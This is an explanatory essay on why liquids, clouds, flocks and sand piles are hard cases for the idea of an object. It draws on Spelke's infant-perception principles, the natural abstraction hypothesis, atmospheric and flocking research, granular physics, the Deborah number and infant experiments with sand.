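# Liquids, clouds, flocks and piles as hard cases for the idea of an object

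## What makes something an object, and what do liquids, clouds, flocks and piles lack?

Psychologists and computer-vision researchers mostly use "object" to mean a body that holds together, has a boundary and moves as a unit. Stones, cups and shirts are objects in this sense. Water is harder to classify. If someone pours a cup of water into two glasses, no water is lost, but it is unclear what happened to the object that was in the cup. Perhaps one thing became two, or perhaps it is still one thing, now in two places. Or perhaps the water was never an object, and only the cup made it look like one. Pouring both glasses back into the cup raises the same question in reverse, and the water has no seam where the two portions met.

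Like liquids, clouds, flocks of birds and piles of sand are hard to treat as objects. This matters because people and many machine learning systems make sense of a scene by splitting it into objects and following each one over time. If the splitting works only for some kinds of matter, "object" may be a less basic category than it seems.

### Spelke's criteria

The usual starting point is the work of Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist who studied how infants divide up what they see. Her early accounts rested on four principles: cohesion, boundedness, continuity and solidity. In *Principles of Object Perception* (1990), she defined cohesion and boundedness exactly and derived continuity and solidity from them.

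Cohesion means that two surface points lie on the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them and stays connected when things move. A finger can travel from the handle of a mug to its rim without leaving the china, and this stays true when somebody lifts the mug. Boundedness means that two points lie on different objects only if no such path links them. Every path between two mugs on a shelf meets a gap or, if the mugs touch, a point of contact that separates as soon as one of them moves.

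Cohesion is the principle that if two points lie on the same object, a lasting path of connected surface points links them. Boundedness is the principle that if two points do not lie on the same object, no such path links them or, equivalently, that if such a path links two points, they lie on the same object. Together, the principles imply that two points lie on the same object exactly when such a path links them. Objects are then the connected pieces of the visible world, provided the connection lasts while things move.

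Continuity follows from cohesion. If a path has to link the points of an object for as long as somebody watches, the points have to exist throughout and cannot jump between places. So if a ball disappears behind one screen and a ball comes out from behind a second, and nothing has crossed the space between the screens, there must be two balls. Solidity follows from boundedness. Two objects cannot share a surface point, because no boundary can run between a point and itself. If each place holds at most one surface point, two objects cannot be in the same place, and a ball that rolls into a wall has to stop.

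Spelke added two weaker rules about how people interpret motion. People see a surface as moving rigidly if they can, and they see separated bodies as moving independently if they can. Rigidity is only a tendency, so a cloth can be an object even though it folds. The rules are incomplete even for solid bodies. They provide no boundary between a horse and its rider while the two move together, and Spelke conceded in a footnote that a small class of "objects" is made of unconnected pieces, such as a bikini that nobody is wearing.

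Water standing still in the cup has one connected surface, so it passes the test. When it is divided between two glasses, no path links the halves, so there are two bodies. But stirring the water creates a difficulty even before it is poured. Spelke treats two surfaces as distinct objects when they slide past each other so that the points along their border change neighbours. In stirred water this happens everywhere at once, so the rule, taken strictly, would break the water into smaller and smaller bodies until there was nothing left to follow.

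Hespos and vanMarle (2012), in *Physics for infants*, give more familiar examples. When a cook rinses vegetables in a colander, the water arrives as one stream, splits over the vegetables, runs out through the holes and joins up again in the sink, while the vegetables stay in the colander. A straw dropped into a drink passes through the surface and comes to rest on the bottom, but it could not pass through a block of wood. Five-month-old infants already seem to expect both results. Hespos and vanMarle treat the straw example as a difference in solidity. But the straw and the water never occupy the same place, because the water moves aside and closes up again, so the missing property again looks like cohesion. Liquids do have continuity, since water, like a stone, does not go in and out of existence.

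A visible edge is not enough to make something an object either. Shadows often have clear edges, but Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998) point out that shadows blend when they meet and break apart when they pass from one surface to another. A shadow also moves with a body it may not be touching.

### Things, stuff and aggregates

A "thing" is an object, rigid or deformable. A squishy ball is a thing because it stays in one piece when it deforms. "Stuff" is liquid or granular matter that flows, divides and merges and has no constant shape. People can pick up, stack and throw things, while stuff swirls, drips or sticks. Hespos, Götz and Grootswagers (2025), in *A world of things and stuff*, connect the contrast to Aristotle, who held that a thing's nature lies in its form, not its matter.

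Flocks and piles need a third term, aggregate, which means a loose collection of separate parts that people can treat as one. The nearest case in Spelke's writing is dust. *Initial knowledge* (Spelke, 1994) requires a material body to occupy space, to push other things aside on contact and to cohere as a unit, and notes that nobody regards the dust floating about a room as one body. A flock fails that test too, because there is air between the birds, but its members steer together and dust particles don't. Sand fits more than one term, since each grain is a tiny thing, sand in bulk is stuff, and a heap of it is an aggregate.

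Before people can count or follow items, they have to decide what counts as one item, which is called individuation. English grammar handles this with two kinds of noun. Count nouns such as "cup" and "pen" take plurals and numbers. Mass nouns such as "mud" and "gold" mostly do not, so English speakers put a unit in front of them, as in "a bucket of mud" or "a bar of gold". According to Hespos and colleagues, all languages express both kinds of meaning but differ in how their grammar marks them. People can compare amounts without individuating anything, for example by seeing that one cup holds more water than another.

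Whether a noun is count or mass is a poor guide to whether it names physical objects. "Furniture" is a mass noun, although every chair is an object. "Cloud", "flock" and "pile" are count nouns, even though clouds, flocks and piles are hard cases. In "a pile of sand", "pile" marks off a countable portion of sand, as "cup" does for water in "a cup of water".

Another term is turnover, the replacement of a thing's material or members while people still regard it as the same thing. A cloud can hang over a mountain top for hours while the wind blows through it, with new droplets forming on one side and old ones evaporating on the other. Flocks gain and lose birds. Water standing in a cup lacks cohesion but has almost no turnover, so the two defects are separate.

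The table compares six cases over the few minutes that a person might spend watching them.

| | Sharp edge | Constant shape | Constant material | Stays in one piece | Can be counted without a container or unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloth | Yes | No, it folds | Yes | Yes, unless it tears | Yes |
| Water in a cup | Yes | No, it takes the cup's | Yes, apart from slight evaporation | Only while the cup holds it | No |
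| Cloud | No | No | No, droplets form and evaporate | No, it splits and merges | Roughly, while clouds keep apart |
| Flock | No | No | Mostly, though birds join and leave | No, there are gaps between the birds | Roughly, while flocks keep apart |
| Sand pile | From a distance; at the foot, grains scatter | Yes, until something disturbs it | Mostly, though grains roll off | No, the grains part at a push | The pile can, the sand cannot |

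Only the stone gets a plain yes in every column. Shape doesn't separate objects from the hard cases, because people readily call a cloth an object even though an undisturbed sand pile keeps its shape better. A clean edge doesn't separate them either, since water in a cup has an edge as clean as the stone's. Only the "stays in one piece" column, which describes cohesion, separates the stone and the cloth from all four hard cases. Counting divides the cases differently, because clouds, flocks and piles can be roughly counted until two of them merge.

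The answers also depend on how long we watch. A splash has a fixed shape over a thousandth of a second. Spelke's definition also depends on time, since connections must last for an "interval of observation", and in 1990 she listed a fuller account of that interval among the things her theory still needed. A regime is a range of conditions, such as timescale, force, density or scale, in which one simplified description works. For example, dry sand supports a walker much as a floor would, but the same sand runs out of a tilted bucket.

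### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction is a short summary of a detailed system that keeps what matters for predicting the rest of the world. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners will arrive at the same abstractions because of how the world is structured. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information about it that is relevant far away. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in daily life. The third is that a wide variety of minds and machines learn roughly the same summaries. If all three are true, an AI system's concept of a tree should roughly match a person's, which would make it much easier to specify what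 people want from such a system.

Wentworth's examples of what people care about are trees, cars and other humans. Solid bodies like these come to mind first because a few numbers can describe them well. A gear contains an enormous number of rattling atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Cohesion keeps the atoms in place relative to one another, so that angle locates all of them well enough. Six numbers roughly describe a stone tumbling through the air, three for its position and three for its orientation. Stirred water can't be summarized this way, because each part of it can move differently.

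But things that aren't objects can have short summaries too. The standard physical example in *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's progress report on this research, is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their motion, so soon only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume are useful for prediction. Wentworth argues that this would be true for any observer, human or alien. Yet a gas has no cohesion, and the box sets its boundary, much as the cup did for the water. So whether a cloud or a flock has a short summary is a separate question from whether that summary describes it as an object. A few failures would not refute the hypothesis, because in slides on the Topos Institute's website Wentworth applies it to most human concepts, not all.

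### Four possible answers

One answer is that any capable learner in this world will divide it into cohesive, bounded bodies, and that water and clouds fall outside this category. Spelke (2024) comes close to this view in *Précis of What Babies Know*, where she counts knowledge of objects among six "core" systems that emerge early in infancy, keep working throughout life and, where researchers have tested them, work the same way in other animals. Hard cases alone can hardly refute such a view. As Spelke observed in 1994, crediting the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, a learner who uses the idea of an object to pick out what to learn about will pass over whatever does not fit, and so will never meet a counterexample. Testing this view would require comparing different learners, including some that start without the idea.

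Another possibility is that things and stuff are two distinct kinds, each with its own principles. Hespos and colleagues favour a division like this, citing infant behaviour, brain imaging and grammar. On this view, a liquid fully counts as stuff, and the border between the two kinds should be fairly clean. Flocks are hard to classify this way because they consist of things but move rather like stuff.

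Objecthood may instead come in degrees, with no clean border, so that the same matter becomes more or less of an object as the timescale, force or density changes. A toy model of a magnet in *Natural Latents*, a companion essay to Wentworth's work, shows what such a change could look like. The model is a grid of tiny magnets, each of which tends to point the same way as its neighbours. When this tendency is weak, knowing the state of one region doesn't help predict a distant one, so the grid needs no overall summary. Once the tendency passes a threshold, most of the magnets line up, and the grid needs a summary, which is the direction they share.

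The last answer makes objecthood depend on the observer's purposes. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) illustrate this view in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, although they do not argue for it. They define objects as groups of physical things that reliably move together when pushed, and they built a set of test images to match, largely by deleting regions from an existing labelled collection. They first removed sky, ground and terrain, which they treated as stuff. Then they removed kitchen sinks, traffic signs and large fixtures, which the original labels treated as things, because these do not move in ordinary life. The resulting list of objects is sensible for a robot arm, but a plumber who has to replace a sink would count it as an object too.

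The view that the regime decides whether something is an object is easy to confuse with the view that the observer's purposes decide, since both allow the same water to be an object on one occasion and not on another. If the regime decides, two observers with different jobs who watch the same water over the same second and at the same scale should agree on whether it is one object, but they could disagree if their purposes decide.

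## How do scientists decide where a cloud, a flock, a pile or a current begins and ends?

Researchers have to draw edges around clouds, flocks, piles and currents to count, measure and follow them, whether or not natural edges exist. Their working definitions all depend partly on physical facts and partly on the researcher's choices, but the balance varies a lot from case to case.

### Clouds

The American Meteorological Society's glossary defines a cloud as a "visible aggregate" of minute water droplets or ice particles in the air. This definition works for everyday use, but it sets no minimum number of droplets, and what is visible depends on the eye or the instrument. The atmospheric scientist Matt Igel asks whether one drop is a cloud, or 50 drops, or 5 million, and concludes that everyone just sets a threshold on something they can measure.

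Scientists commonly define a cloud's edge by water content, the mass of liquid or ice in a given volume of air, or by optical depth, a measure of how much light the cloud blocks. Each extra unit of optical depth cuts the light that passes straight through to about 37 percent of its previous level, so about 14 percent gets through at an optical depth of 2. The same mass of water blocks more light when the droplets are smaller. As a result, according to DeWitt's *Clouds, their edges, and how to define them*, a definition based on condensed water never puts the boundary in precisely the same place as one based on opacity.

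After choosing a quantity to measure, researchers still need a cut-off. Li, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Low-Level Cloud Systems with Topology*, report that their field has no agreed threshold for low clouds. In a satellite image of central Europe from the morning of 1 May 2018, a thick patch of cloud and a thinner patch beside it count as one cloud until the optical-depth threshold reaches 9, when they count as two. The team chose 9 because it was the lowest value that reasonably separated the clouds, so they already had a view about how many clouds there were when they set the threshold. They needed 10 for an image from four hours later, and used 2 for the cloud decks over the ocean west of Africa. People watching the sky from the ground count much thinner cloud, down to an optical depth of roughly 0.15.

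Raising the minimum optical depth that counts as cloud can increase or decrease the number of clouds. Suppose two thick cores, with optical depths of 12 and 10, are joined by a bridge with an optical depth of 9. At a threshold of 8 there is one cloud. At 9.5 the bridge drops out and there are two. At 11 the weaker core drops out, leaving one, and at 13 there are none. The sky is the same in every case, which is partly why philosophers like to use clouds in puzzles about how many things there are.

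After setting the threshold, cloud researchers use a rule close to Spelke's rule of connected paths, except that the paths run through cloudy pixels. Li and colleagues let a path step diagonally from pixel to pixel, but DeWitt, Garrett and Rees (2025), in *Toward less subjective metrics for quantifying the shape and organization of clouds*, do not. If two patches touch only at a corner, Li's team therefore counts one cloud and DeWitt's team counts two.

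The air around a cloud changes gradually, which makes the cloud's edge even harder to place. In *On the twilight zone between clouds and aerosols*, Koren, Remer and colleagues (2007) found a belt of damp haze and forming and evaporating cloud fragments that extends tens of kilometres into supposedly cloud-free sky. Koren estimated in TerraDaily's *Widespread Twilight Zone Detected Around Clouds* that 30 to 60 percent of the atmosphere previously labelled "cloud-free" is affected. Some of the extra brightness near clouds is sunlight that the clouds scatter sideways, which could make the zone look wider than it is. But NASA researchers also detected the zone with a satellite lidar, an instrument that sends out its own light, and found that over oceans it typically reached about 15 kilometres from the clouds. Bar-Or, Koren and colleagues, in *Radiative properties of humidified aerosols in cloudy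 environment*, cite studies in which haze readings depended exponentially on the distance to the nearest cloud, out to 30 kilometres. An exponential decline has no natural end, so giving the zone a width requires a second threshold.

Nearly a tenth of the profiles in a year of satellite lidar data contained a layer somewhere between cloud and haze, according to Universitat de Girona's *New satellite study reveals a widespread transition zone in the sky* (2025). That figure partly reflects the software, since most of these layers qualified because a standard algorithm assigned no confidence to either label. Ground instruments disagree too. *The thin border between cloud and aerosol* compares several of them in Girona, Spain, and Boulder, Colorado, and reports that in more than 5 percent of daytime hours, whether the sky counts as cloudless or cloudy depends on the observing system. The Girona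 team proposes either adding a third category or treating all suspended particles as a continuum.

Some researchers have tried to define a cloud's edge without choosing a threshold. DeWitt describes a proposal by Tim Garrett's research group that puts the edge where buoyancy passes through zero, because air inside clouds tends to be lighter than its surroundings and rise, while the air outside tends to sink. This is an improvement, since the difference between rising and sinking doesn't depend on a researcher's choice. But it is only a tendency, and air in a dissipating cloud can sink. DeWitt, who belonged to the group, would rather give up the division into cloud and clear sky and treat the difference as one of degree.

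Others think the right edge depends on the job. *What is a Cloud*, a discussion of how satellite algorithms detect clouds, suggests that the best answer to its title may be to ask "why do you need to know?" Someone measuring sea temperature from space has to discard pixels with even thin cloud in them, while someone tracking thunderstorms can ignore thin cloud. This gives only limited support to the view that objecthood depends on the observer's purposes. The purpose determines which quantity and threshold to use, but the atmosphere determines where that threshold falls, and two people with different jobs who use the same threshold on the same image will get the same edge.

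Some facts about cloud edges barely depend on the threshold. In 1982 the physicist Shaun Lovejoy compared the perimeters and areas of clouds and rain areas, from about one square kilometre to more than a million. He found that four times the area meant about 2.5 times the perimeter, whereas it would mean only twice the perimeter if large clouds were enlarged copies of small smooth ones. The perimeter grew in proportion to the square root of the area raised to a power *D* of about 1.35. *D* is a fractal dimension, which is 1 for a smooth line and approaches 2 for a line so crinkled that it nearly fills the plane. If the edge is equally crinkled at every scale, its measured length also depends on the ruler, and a ruler ten times shorter gives a perimeter more than twice as long.

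DeWitt, Garrett and Rees checked this method on 72 satellite images and found a flaw. Lovejoy's formula gives a true fractal dimension only if a cloud's area doesn't depend on the resolution of the image, but small holes in clouds vanish in a coarse image. When they left the holes in, *D* rose from 1.41 for the smallest clouds to about 1.7 for the largest. When they filled the holes, the dependence on size was no longer statistically significant. They then repeated the measurement with different thresholds for how much sunlight a pixel must reflect to count as cloud.

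| Share of sunlight a pixel must reflect to count as cloud | Cloud cover in one example image | *D* across all 72 images, holes filled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1.359 |
| 15% | 31% | 1.355 |
| 20% | 23% | 1.354 |
| 25% | 16% | 1.351 |
| 35% | 6% | 1.353 |

Across the range of thresholds, cloud cover in the example image falls by a factor of almost seven, while *D* changes by less than one percent. So researchers who disagree about where the clouds are, and even how many there are, can still agree on how rough their edges are. A related dimension, which describes how the whole field of clouds is arranged, is less stable and falls from 1.77 to 1.69.

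DeWitt and colleagues conclude that it may be better to stop dividing the sky into clouds. They point out that nobody divides wind or temperature into separate things, although both vary continuously, as reflected sunlight does. In *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics*, DeWitt (2026) adds that a theory's basic entities are simplifications, like its equations, and that no mathematical law forces anyone to think in terms of fluids, let alone clouds. The dissertation's simulation builds the atmosphere from overlapping disturbances of many sizes, which DeWitt calls "turbulons".

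To study how clouds grow and die, scientists have to decide which cloud at 10:00 is the same as which cloud at 9:45. Li and colleagues compared three programs for doing this. PyFLEXTRKR links clouds in successive images if they overlap enough. The program tobac reduces each cloud to one point and matches points between images so that the total squared distance between them is small. The team's own program gives each cloud several anchor points, one for each peak in optical depth, and calculates how likely each is to correspond to each point in the next image. It also groups clouds within 4 kilometres of one another, on the grounds that most of a cloud's effect on radiation falls within that distance.

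On the morning of 1 August 2023, these programs gave three different histories for one patch of cloud off Africa. PyFLEXTRKR recorded a split at 09:45 and a merger at 10:00, which ended the newer piece's track. In tobac's output, the same split and merger produced three new tracks because the program counted the clouds after each event as new. The team's own program recorded no split because the pieces never drifted far enough apart. When a cloud system does split, that program continues the main track with the largest suitable piece and records the others as secondary tracks. This is a sensible way to keep records, but it's hard to see what fact about the cloud would make it correct.

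No one has a set of right answers for testing cloud-tracking programs, so Li and colleagues looked at how long the tracks lasted, how steady each cloud's average optical depth remained and how straight its path was. They grant that some clouds really are short-lived, but these tests still favour programs whose clouds behave like objects, in that they persist, keep their properties and move smoothly.

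### Flocks

A flock has no sharp edge, but its boundary is easier to define in one respect because the birds themselves have sharp edges. Between 2005 and 2007, physicists photographed starlings from the roof of a museum in Rome and reconstructed each bird's position in three dimensions. They needed to know where a flock ended to calculate its volume or density.

The obvious way to draw a flock's border is to stretch an imaginary sheet tightly around the outermost birds. This requires no choices, but flocks often have deep hollows, and the sheet encloses the empty air inside them. Cavagna, Giardina and colleagues (2008), in *The STARFLAG handbook on collective animal behaviour*, excluded the hollows by rolling an imaginary sphere around the outside of the flock. The sphere goes wherever it can without enclosing a bird, and every bird it touches is on the border. A very large sphere misses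 the hollows, while a very small one passes between the birds and splits the flock. The researchers state that a border with hollows has no absolute definition, because someone has to choose the sphere's radius.

The team chose the sphere's radius by shrinking the sphere and tracking the calculated density of the flock's interior. The density jumped each time the sphere became small enough to enter a real hollow, because the volume suddenly fell while few birds left the interior. These jumps revealed the sizes of the hollows, and the team set the radius to match the smallest real one. *An empirical study of large, naturally occurring starling flocks* (2008) used such borders to measure a flock's volume and its thickness, which it defined as the diameter of the largest sphere that fits inside the flock.

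This is a better position than the cloud researchers', because the data help set the radius. But the method works only with many birds. In a flock of 20, every bird is on the border, and in a flock of 100 only about three are inside. The method also assumes that there is one flock. *Density distributions and depth in flocks* (2019), a study of simulated flocks, makes this assumption explicit by choosing the smallest carving scale that leaves all the animals in a single connected group, so its procedure can't show that there were really two flocks.

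Another reason to call a flock one thing is that its members respond together. In *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks*, Cavagna, Cimarelli and colleagues (2009) measured this in 24 flocks of 122 to 4,268 birds, which were between 9.1 and 85.7 metres across. All the flocks were highly aligned, but this doesn't show that the birds responded to one another, since they would also be aligned if each one followed a leader and ignored the rest. So the team subtracted the flock's average velocity from each bird's velocity, which left the bird's own deviation, such as a slight drift to the left. They then measured how the similarity between two birds' deviations depended on the distance between them.

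Nearby birds deviated in nearly the same way. The similarity fell with distance, reached zero at what the team called the correlation length, and then became negative. It has to cross zero somewhere, because the deviations add up to zero across the flock. Surprisingly, the correlation length was about 0.35 times the size of the flock in every flock, or roughly 3 metres in the smallest and 30 in the largest. Yet earlier work had shown that each starling interacts with only about seven neighbours. Two big regions with opposite deviations spanned the whole flock, whatever its size. If influence faded over a fixed distance, large flocks would instead contain many patches that moved independently. Changes in speed followed the same pattern, with a ratio of 0.36.

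If this is right, a flock has no independent parts, so it can be one thing even though its parts don't touch. Information-based measures of individuality build on this general kind of dependence. *Density-Independent Model of Self-Propelled Particles* (2013) raises a serious objection. When flocks are small, a large but finite correlation length can look as if it grows with the flock, and the Rome team had only a few flocks, some of which may have differed mainly in density. In a check of their own, the team replaced the birds' deviations with artificial ones that faded over a chosen distance. Once that distance exceeded the size of the flock, the results were barely distinguishable from the real data. The measurements therefore can't exclude a limit somewhere beyond 86 metres, though they do show that the flocks over Rome were all well within it. A later paper on starlings, *Marginal speed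 confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control* (2021), again reports speed correlations that grow with flock size, and calls their origin "far from being trivial".

Birds in a flock keep changing places as the flock moves together. Cavagna, Duarte Queirós and colleagues tracked individual birds in six starling flocks and found that a bird loses half of its ten nearest neighbours in about 3.5 seconds (*Diffusion of individual birds in starling flocks*, 2012). This figure is approximate because it comes from a flock they could track for only 3.4 seconds. A simple model of random drift predicts the reshuffling well, and the birds show no sign of trying to stay with particular neighbours. A flock is therefore nearly a fixed arrangement of birds over a tenth of a second, but probably more like a stirred liquid over a minute.

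Birds at the edge of the same flock move differently. If they drifted at random, they would leave the border after about 0.8 seconds, but they stayed there for about 2.5. This is partly because a bird at the edge can drift outwards and still be at the edge. Cavagna and colleagues suggest that the birds inside may also resist giving up their safer places. Either way, being on the border affects how a bird moves, so the border is more than a line that physicists draw for convenience.

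### Piles

Dry sand poured on a table forms a cone. Adding more sand makes the cone bigger but not much steeper, because the extra grains slide down. The slope at which the sliding stops is called the angle of repose, and for dry sand it is usually between 30 and 35 degrees.

The standard explanation treats the top layer of sand like a block on a ramp. Gravity pulls the layer downhill with a force proportional to the sine of the slope angle, and friction can resist with a force proportional to the cosine times a friction coefficient. The layer stays put while the tangent of the angle is smaller than the coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.65, the limit is 33 degrees. A careful pourer can often build a real pile a few degrees steeper than its limit before it gives way. Within those few degrees, whether the surface holds depends on the pile's history and how much it is disturbed.

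When the slope does give way, only a thin layer moves. The grains underneath stay where they are, so one pile is a liquid on top and a solid below. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp either. Under a steady surface flow, the deeper grains creep at speeds that fall quickly with depth, so where the "solid" begins depends on how long someone watches for movement.

The lower part of the pile holds because it has jammed, meaning its grains are packed so tightly that they block one another's movement. Frictionless balls of equal size, packed at random, jam when they fill about 64 percent of the space. Rough grains can jam at lower densities. Frictionless balls need six contacts each, on average, to hold one another in place, because each ball can move in three directions and each contact blocks one movement but is shared by two balls.

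Jamming also depends on pressure. Vacuum-packed coffee is as hard as a brick because the atmosphere squeezes the grounds together through the packet. When someone cuts the packet open, the grounds pour out. If "object" means something people can pick up, stack and throw, the coffee stops being one when air gets in, although no grain has changed.

Shaking or stirring sand hard enough turns it into something like a gas, with grains that fly about and touch only in brief collisions. Unlike air molecules, the grains settle back into a heap once the shaking stops, because they lose energy in every collision and thermal motion is too weak to keep them moving. Lifting a half-millimetre grain by its own width takes more than a hundred billion times the typical thermal energy of a molecule at room temperature.

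Physicists can predict how sand will behave from the inertial number, which is one time divided by another. The first is the time a grain takes to drop into a gap beneath it under the pressure from above. The second is the time one layer of grains takes to slide past the next by about the width of a grain. When the inertial number is below about 0.001, the sand deforms slowly, like a solid giving way. Up to about 0.1 it flows like a liquid, and beyond that collisions dominate and it behaves increasingly like a gas.

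For half-millimetre grains under five centimetres of sand, the dropping time is about a thousandth of a second. If each layer slides past the next by one grain width every ten seconds, the inertial number is 0.0001, and the sand counts as a solid. At ten grain widths per second it is 0.01, and the sand is a liquid. At a thousand per second it is about 1, well into the gas range. The boundaries are approximate, and researchers place them slightly differently, but the calculation doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. This makes sand one of the better examples for the view that the regime decides.

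### Currents

Unlike a pile or a flock, an ocean current has no grains or birds by which to define it. The water in the Gulf Stream is the same kind of stuff as the water next to it, and no surface separates them. One could define a current as the region where water moves faster than some chosen speed, but its boundary would then depend on that choice, just as a cloud's boundary depends on the chosen threshold. This definition also doesn't settle whether the water in the current stays there.

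Researchers answer that second question by finding Lagrangian coherent structures. These are boundaries that move with the fluid, and little fluid crosses them over a chosen period. "Lagrangian" means that the researcher follows pieces of fluid as they travel, instead of watching fluid pass fixed points.

To look for them, a researcher picks a period, say three days, and takes a measured or simulated record of the water's velocity. A computer then tracks a grid of imaginary drops through this flow and calculates how far neighbouring drops move apart. If two drops start 1 kilometre apart and finish 20 kilometres apart, the stretching rate is the natural logarithm of 20, divided by three days, or about 1 per day. Most neighbours separate much less than this. On a map of the stretching rate, the high values often form thin ridges, and water on one side of a ridge ends up somewhere quite different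 from water on the other. Running the flow backwards in time shows a second set of lines, towards which drifting material gathers. Spilled oil, for example, tends to collect in long streaks along them.

Some closed loops in a current hardly stretch, and the water inside them travels together, so eddies look like possible objects. However, Johnson (2021) explains in *The squeezes, stretches, and whirls of turbulence* that which swirling motions show up in a turbulent flow depends on the size of the filter the researcher applies.

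This method finds a form of cohesion in matter that seemed to have none, such as stirred water. Spelke left open how long connections must last, but a researcher using this method must first specify a time interval, and the result applies only to that interval. Few drops separate within an hour, so there may be no boundary worth drawing, while turbulence over a year may have folded the boundaries into a tangle too fine to be useful.

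The observer's motion makes no difference to these boundaries. A sailor drifting with the current and a person on the shore will measure different velocities, and may disagree about where the water is swirling at a given instant. But they will agree about how far apart two drops are, and so about the stretching. Researchers still use several methods to find the boundaries, and the results don't always match. Ridges of strong stretching can also appear where layers of water slide past one another with no real barrier between them.

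### The Deborah number and silicone putty

Time has come up in almost every case so far, and for some materials a single ratio captures its role. The engineer Marcus Reiner proposed it in an after-dinner speech to a congress on rheology, the study of how matter flows, in August 1963. As Physics Today's *The Deborah number* recounts, Reiner took the name from the biblical prophetess Deborah, who sang of mountains melting before the Lord. He thought that "flowed" was closer to the Hebrew, and remarked that mountains do flow if one watches for long enough. In the printed version of the speech, Reiner (1964) defined the ratio as

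Deborah number = time of relaxation / time of observation.

The relaxation time is roughly how long a material keeps pushing back after it has been deformed. To measure it, scientists squash a piece of the material, hold it in its new shape, and track how hard it pushes back. In the simplest model the push fades exponentially, and the relaxation time is how long it takes to fall to 37 percent of its starting value. A material springs back like a solid if its relaxation time is much longer than the observation, and flows if it is much shorter.

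Silicone putty, the toy that bounces but also flows into a puddle, is easy to observe over times both shorter and longer than its relaxation time. If that time is 0.1 seconds, a round figure for illustration, and a bouncing ball of putty touches the floor for 0.005 seconds, the Deborah number is 0.1 divided by 0.005, or 20. In the simple model, the putty still has about 95 percent of its push when it leaves the floor, so it bounces. If the ball sits on a table for ten minutes, the Deborah number is 0.1 divided by 600, or about 0.0002, and the ball spreads under its own weight. If someone squeezes it for 0.1 seconds, the number is 1, and the putty partly springs back and partly stays squashed. Real putty has a range of relaxation times, so these numbers are only a guide, but those for bouncing and spreading differ by a factor of about 100,000, so a rough estimate is enough to tell them apart.

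Whether the putty acts as a solid depends on how long the process lasts, not on how long someone watches, so the phrase "time of observation" is misleading. The putty bounces even if someone plans to watch it all afternoon. Water's relaxation time is around a trillionth of a second, so in daily life it is always a liquid. A splash looks frozen in a photograph only because the water barely moves during the exposure.

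Scientists can use the Deborah number to tell whether something will keep its shape, but some objects, such as cloth, don't keep theirs. The puddle of putty is still in one piece, and someone can peel it off the table and roll it back into a ball. The ball stretches into a long string when pulled slowly but snaps in two when pulled sharply, which is when the Deborah number is high and the putty is at its most solid.

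## How do infants treat sand, liquids and moving groups?

Infants are useful for studying how people divide up what they see, because a five-month-old has learned no physics and is many months from mastering count and mass nouns. If infants could follow a heap of sand as easily as a block, cohesion would matter less to the idea of an object than Spelke's theory implies. In several experiments, infants lose track of sand they have just watched someone pour, but in others, younger infants correctly anticipate what sand and water will do.

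### How researchers test infants

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers time how long they look at things. A textbook from Macmillan explains that infants are assumed to look longer at events that conflict with what they know, because such events tend to surprise or at least interest them. Renée Baillargeon and colleagues introduced the technique in 1985. They let infants watch a solid screen swing back and forth through a half circle, and then put a box in its path. The screen then either stopped when it reached the box or kept going as if the box were not there. Infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already seen the screen make that full swing many times.

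Psychologists habituate infants by showing them the same event until they lose interest. Susan Hespos's laboratory at Northwestern University, which ran many of the experiments with sand and liquids, ends a trial when the infant looks away for two seconds in a row or has looked for a total of 60 seconds. The habituation phase ends when looking time over three trials falls to half that of the first three, or after nine trials. Assistants in another room time the looks from a video of the infant's face, and parents close their eyes during the test.

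Longer looking shows that infants can tell two events apart, but researchers have to infer why. Infants sometimes prefer a familiar sight to a new one. *Perception Precedes Computation* describes a retest of a 1992 experiment from which Karen Wynn concluded that babies could add one toy to another. In the retest, girls tended to behave as Wynn would have predicted, while the familiarity of the displays tended to influence boys. Results are even harder to interpret when infants look equally long at both events. They may have no expectation, or they may have had one and forgotten the first half of the event.

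### Losing track of sand

Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando (2002), in *Objects are individuals but stuff doesn't count*, tested whether 8-month-olds could keep track of two portions of sand. They compared the sand with two objects. One was a rigid cone, 15 centimetres across and coated in sand, which hung from a string and looked exactly like a pile of sand when it sat on the stage floor. The other was a lump of soft toy gel in sand-coloured cloth, which looked similar. Before the experiment, each infant handled either the sand or one of the objects for 30 seconds.

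In the main test, an experimenter lowered an object or poured a pile of sand onto the stage, then hid it behind a screen. The experimenter then lowered or poured a second one behind the same screen, some distance from the first. When the screen was removed, the infant saw either two items, the correct number, or only one. Infants often prefer looking at two things over one, so the team measured each infant's preference beforehand and checked whether it shifted towards the single item during the test.

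With one screen, infants succeeded only with the rigid object. The team then repeated the experiment with two screens, one for each item. The table shows how many infants shifted towards the single item, and the average shift, calculated from the mean looking times.

| | Rigid object | Flexible object | Sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen: infants who shifted | 14 of 16 | 8 of 14 | 6 of 16 |
| One screen: average shift | +2.6 seconds | −1.1 seconds | −0.3 seconds |
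| Two screens: infants who shifted | 12 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 6 of 15 |
| Two screens: average shift | +2.8 seconds | +3.1 seconds | −2.2 seconds |

Sand lacks both rigidity and cohesion, so comparing it only with a rigid object can't show which property matters. The experiment therefore needed a flexible gel object that changed shape as often as the sand did but stayed in one piece throughout. The gel object went from a folded rectangle to a dangling line to a heap, while the sand went from a cupful to a stream to a pile.

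There are two possible reasons why infants fail the one-screen test with items that change shape. They may need to picture what they will find behind the screen, which is difficult if the item keeps changing shape, or they may not know whether two soft items will stay apart or merge into one large heap. Using two screens rules out a merger but makes the final shape no easier to predict. Infants succeeded with the flexible object when there were two screens, so the trouble with one screen was probably the possibility of a merger. They still failed with sand, and Huntley-Fenner and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is probably the sand's lack of cohesion.

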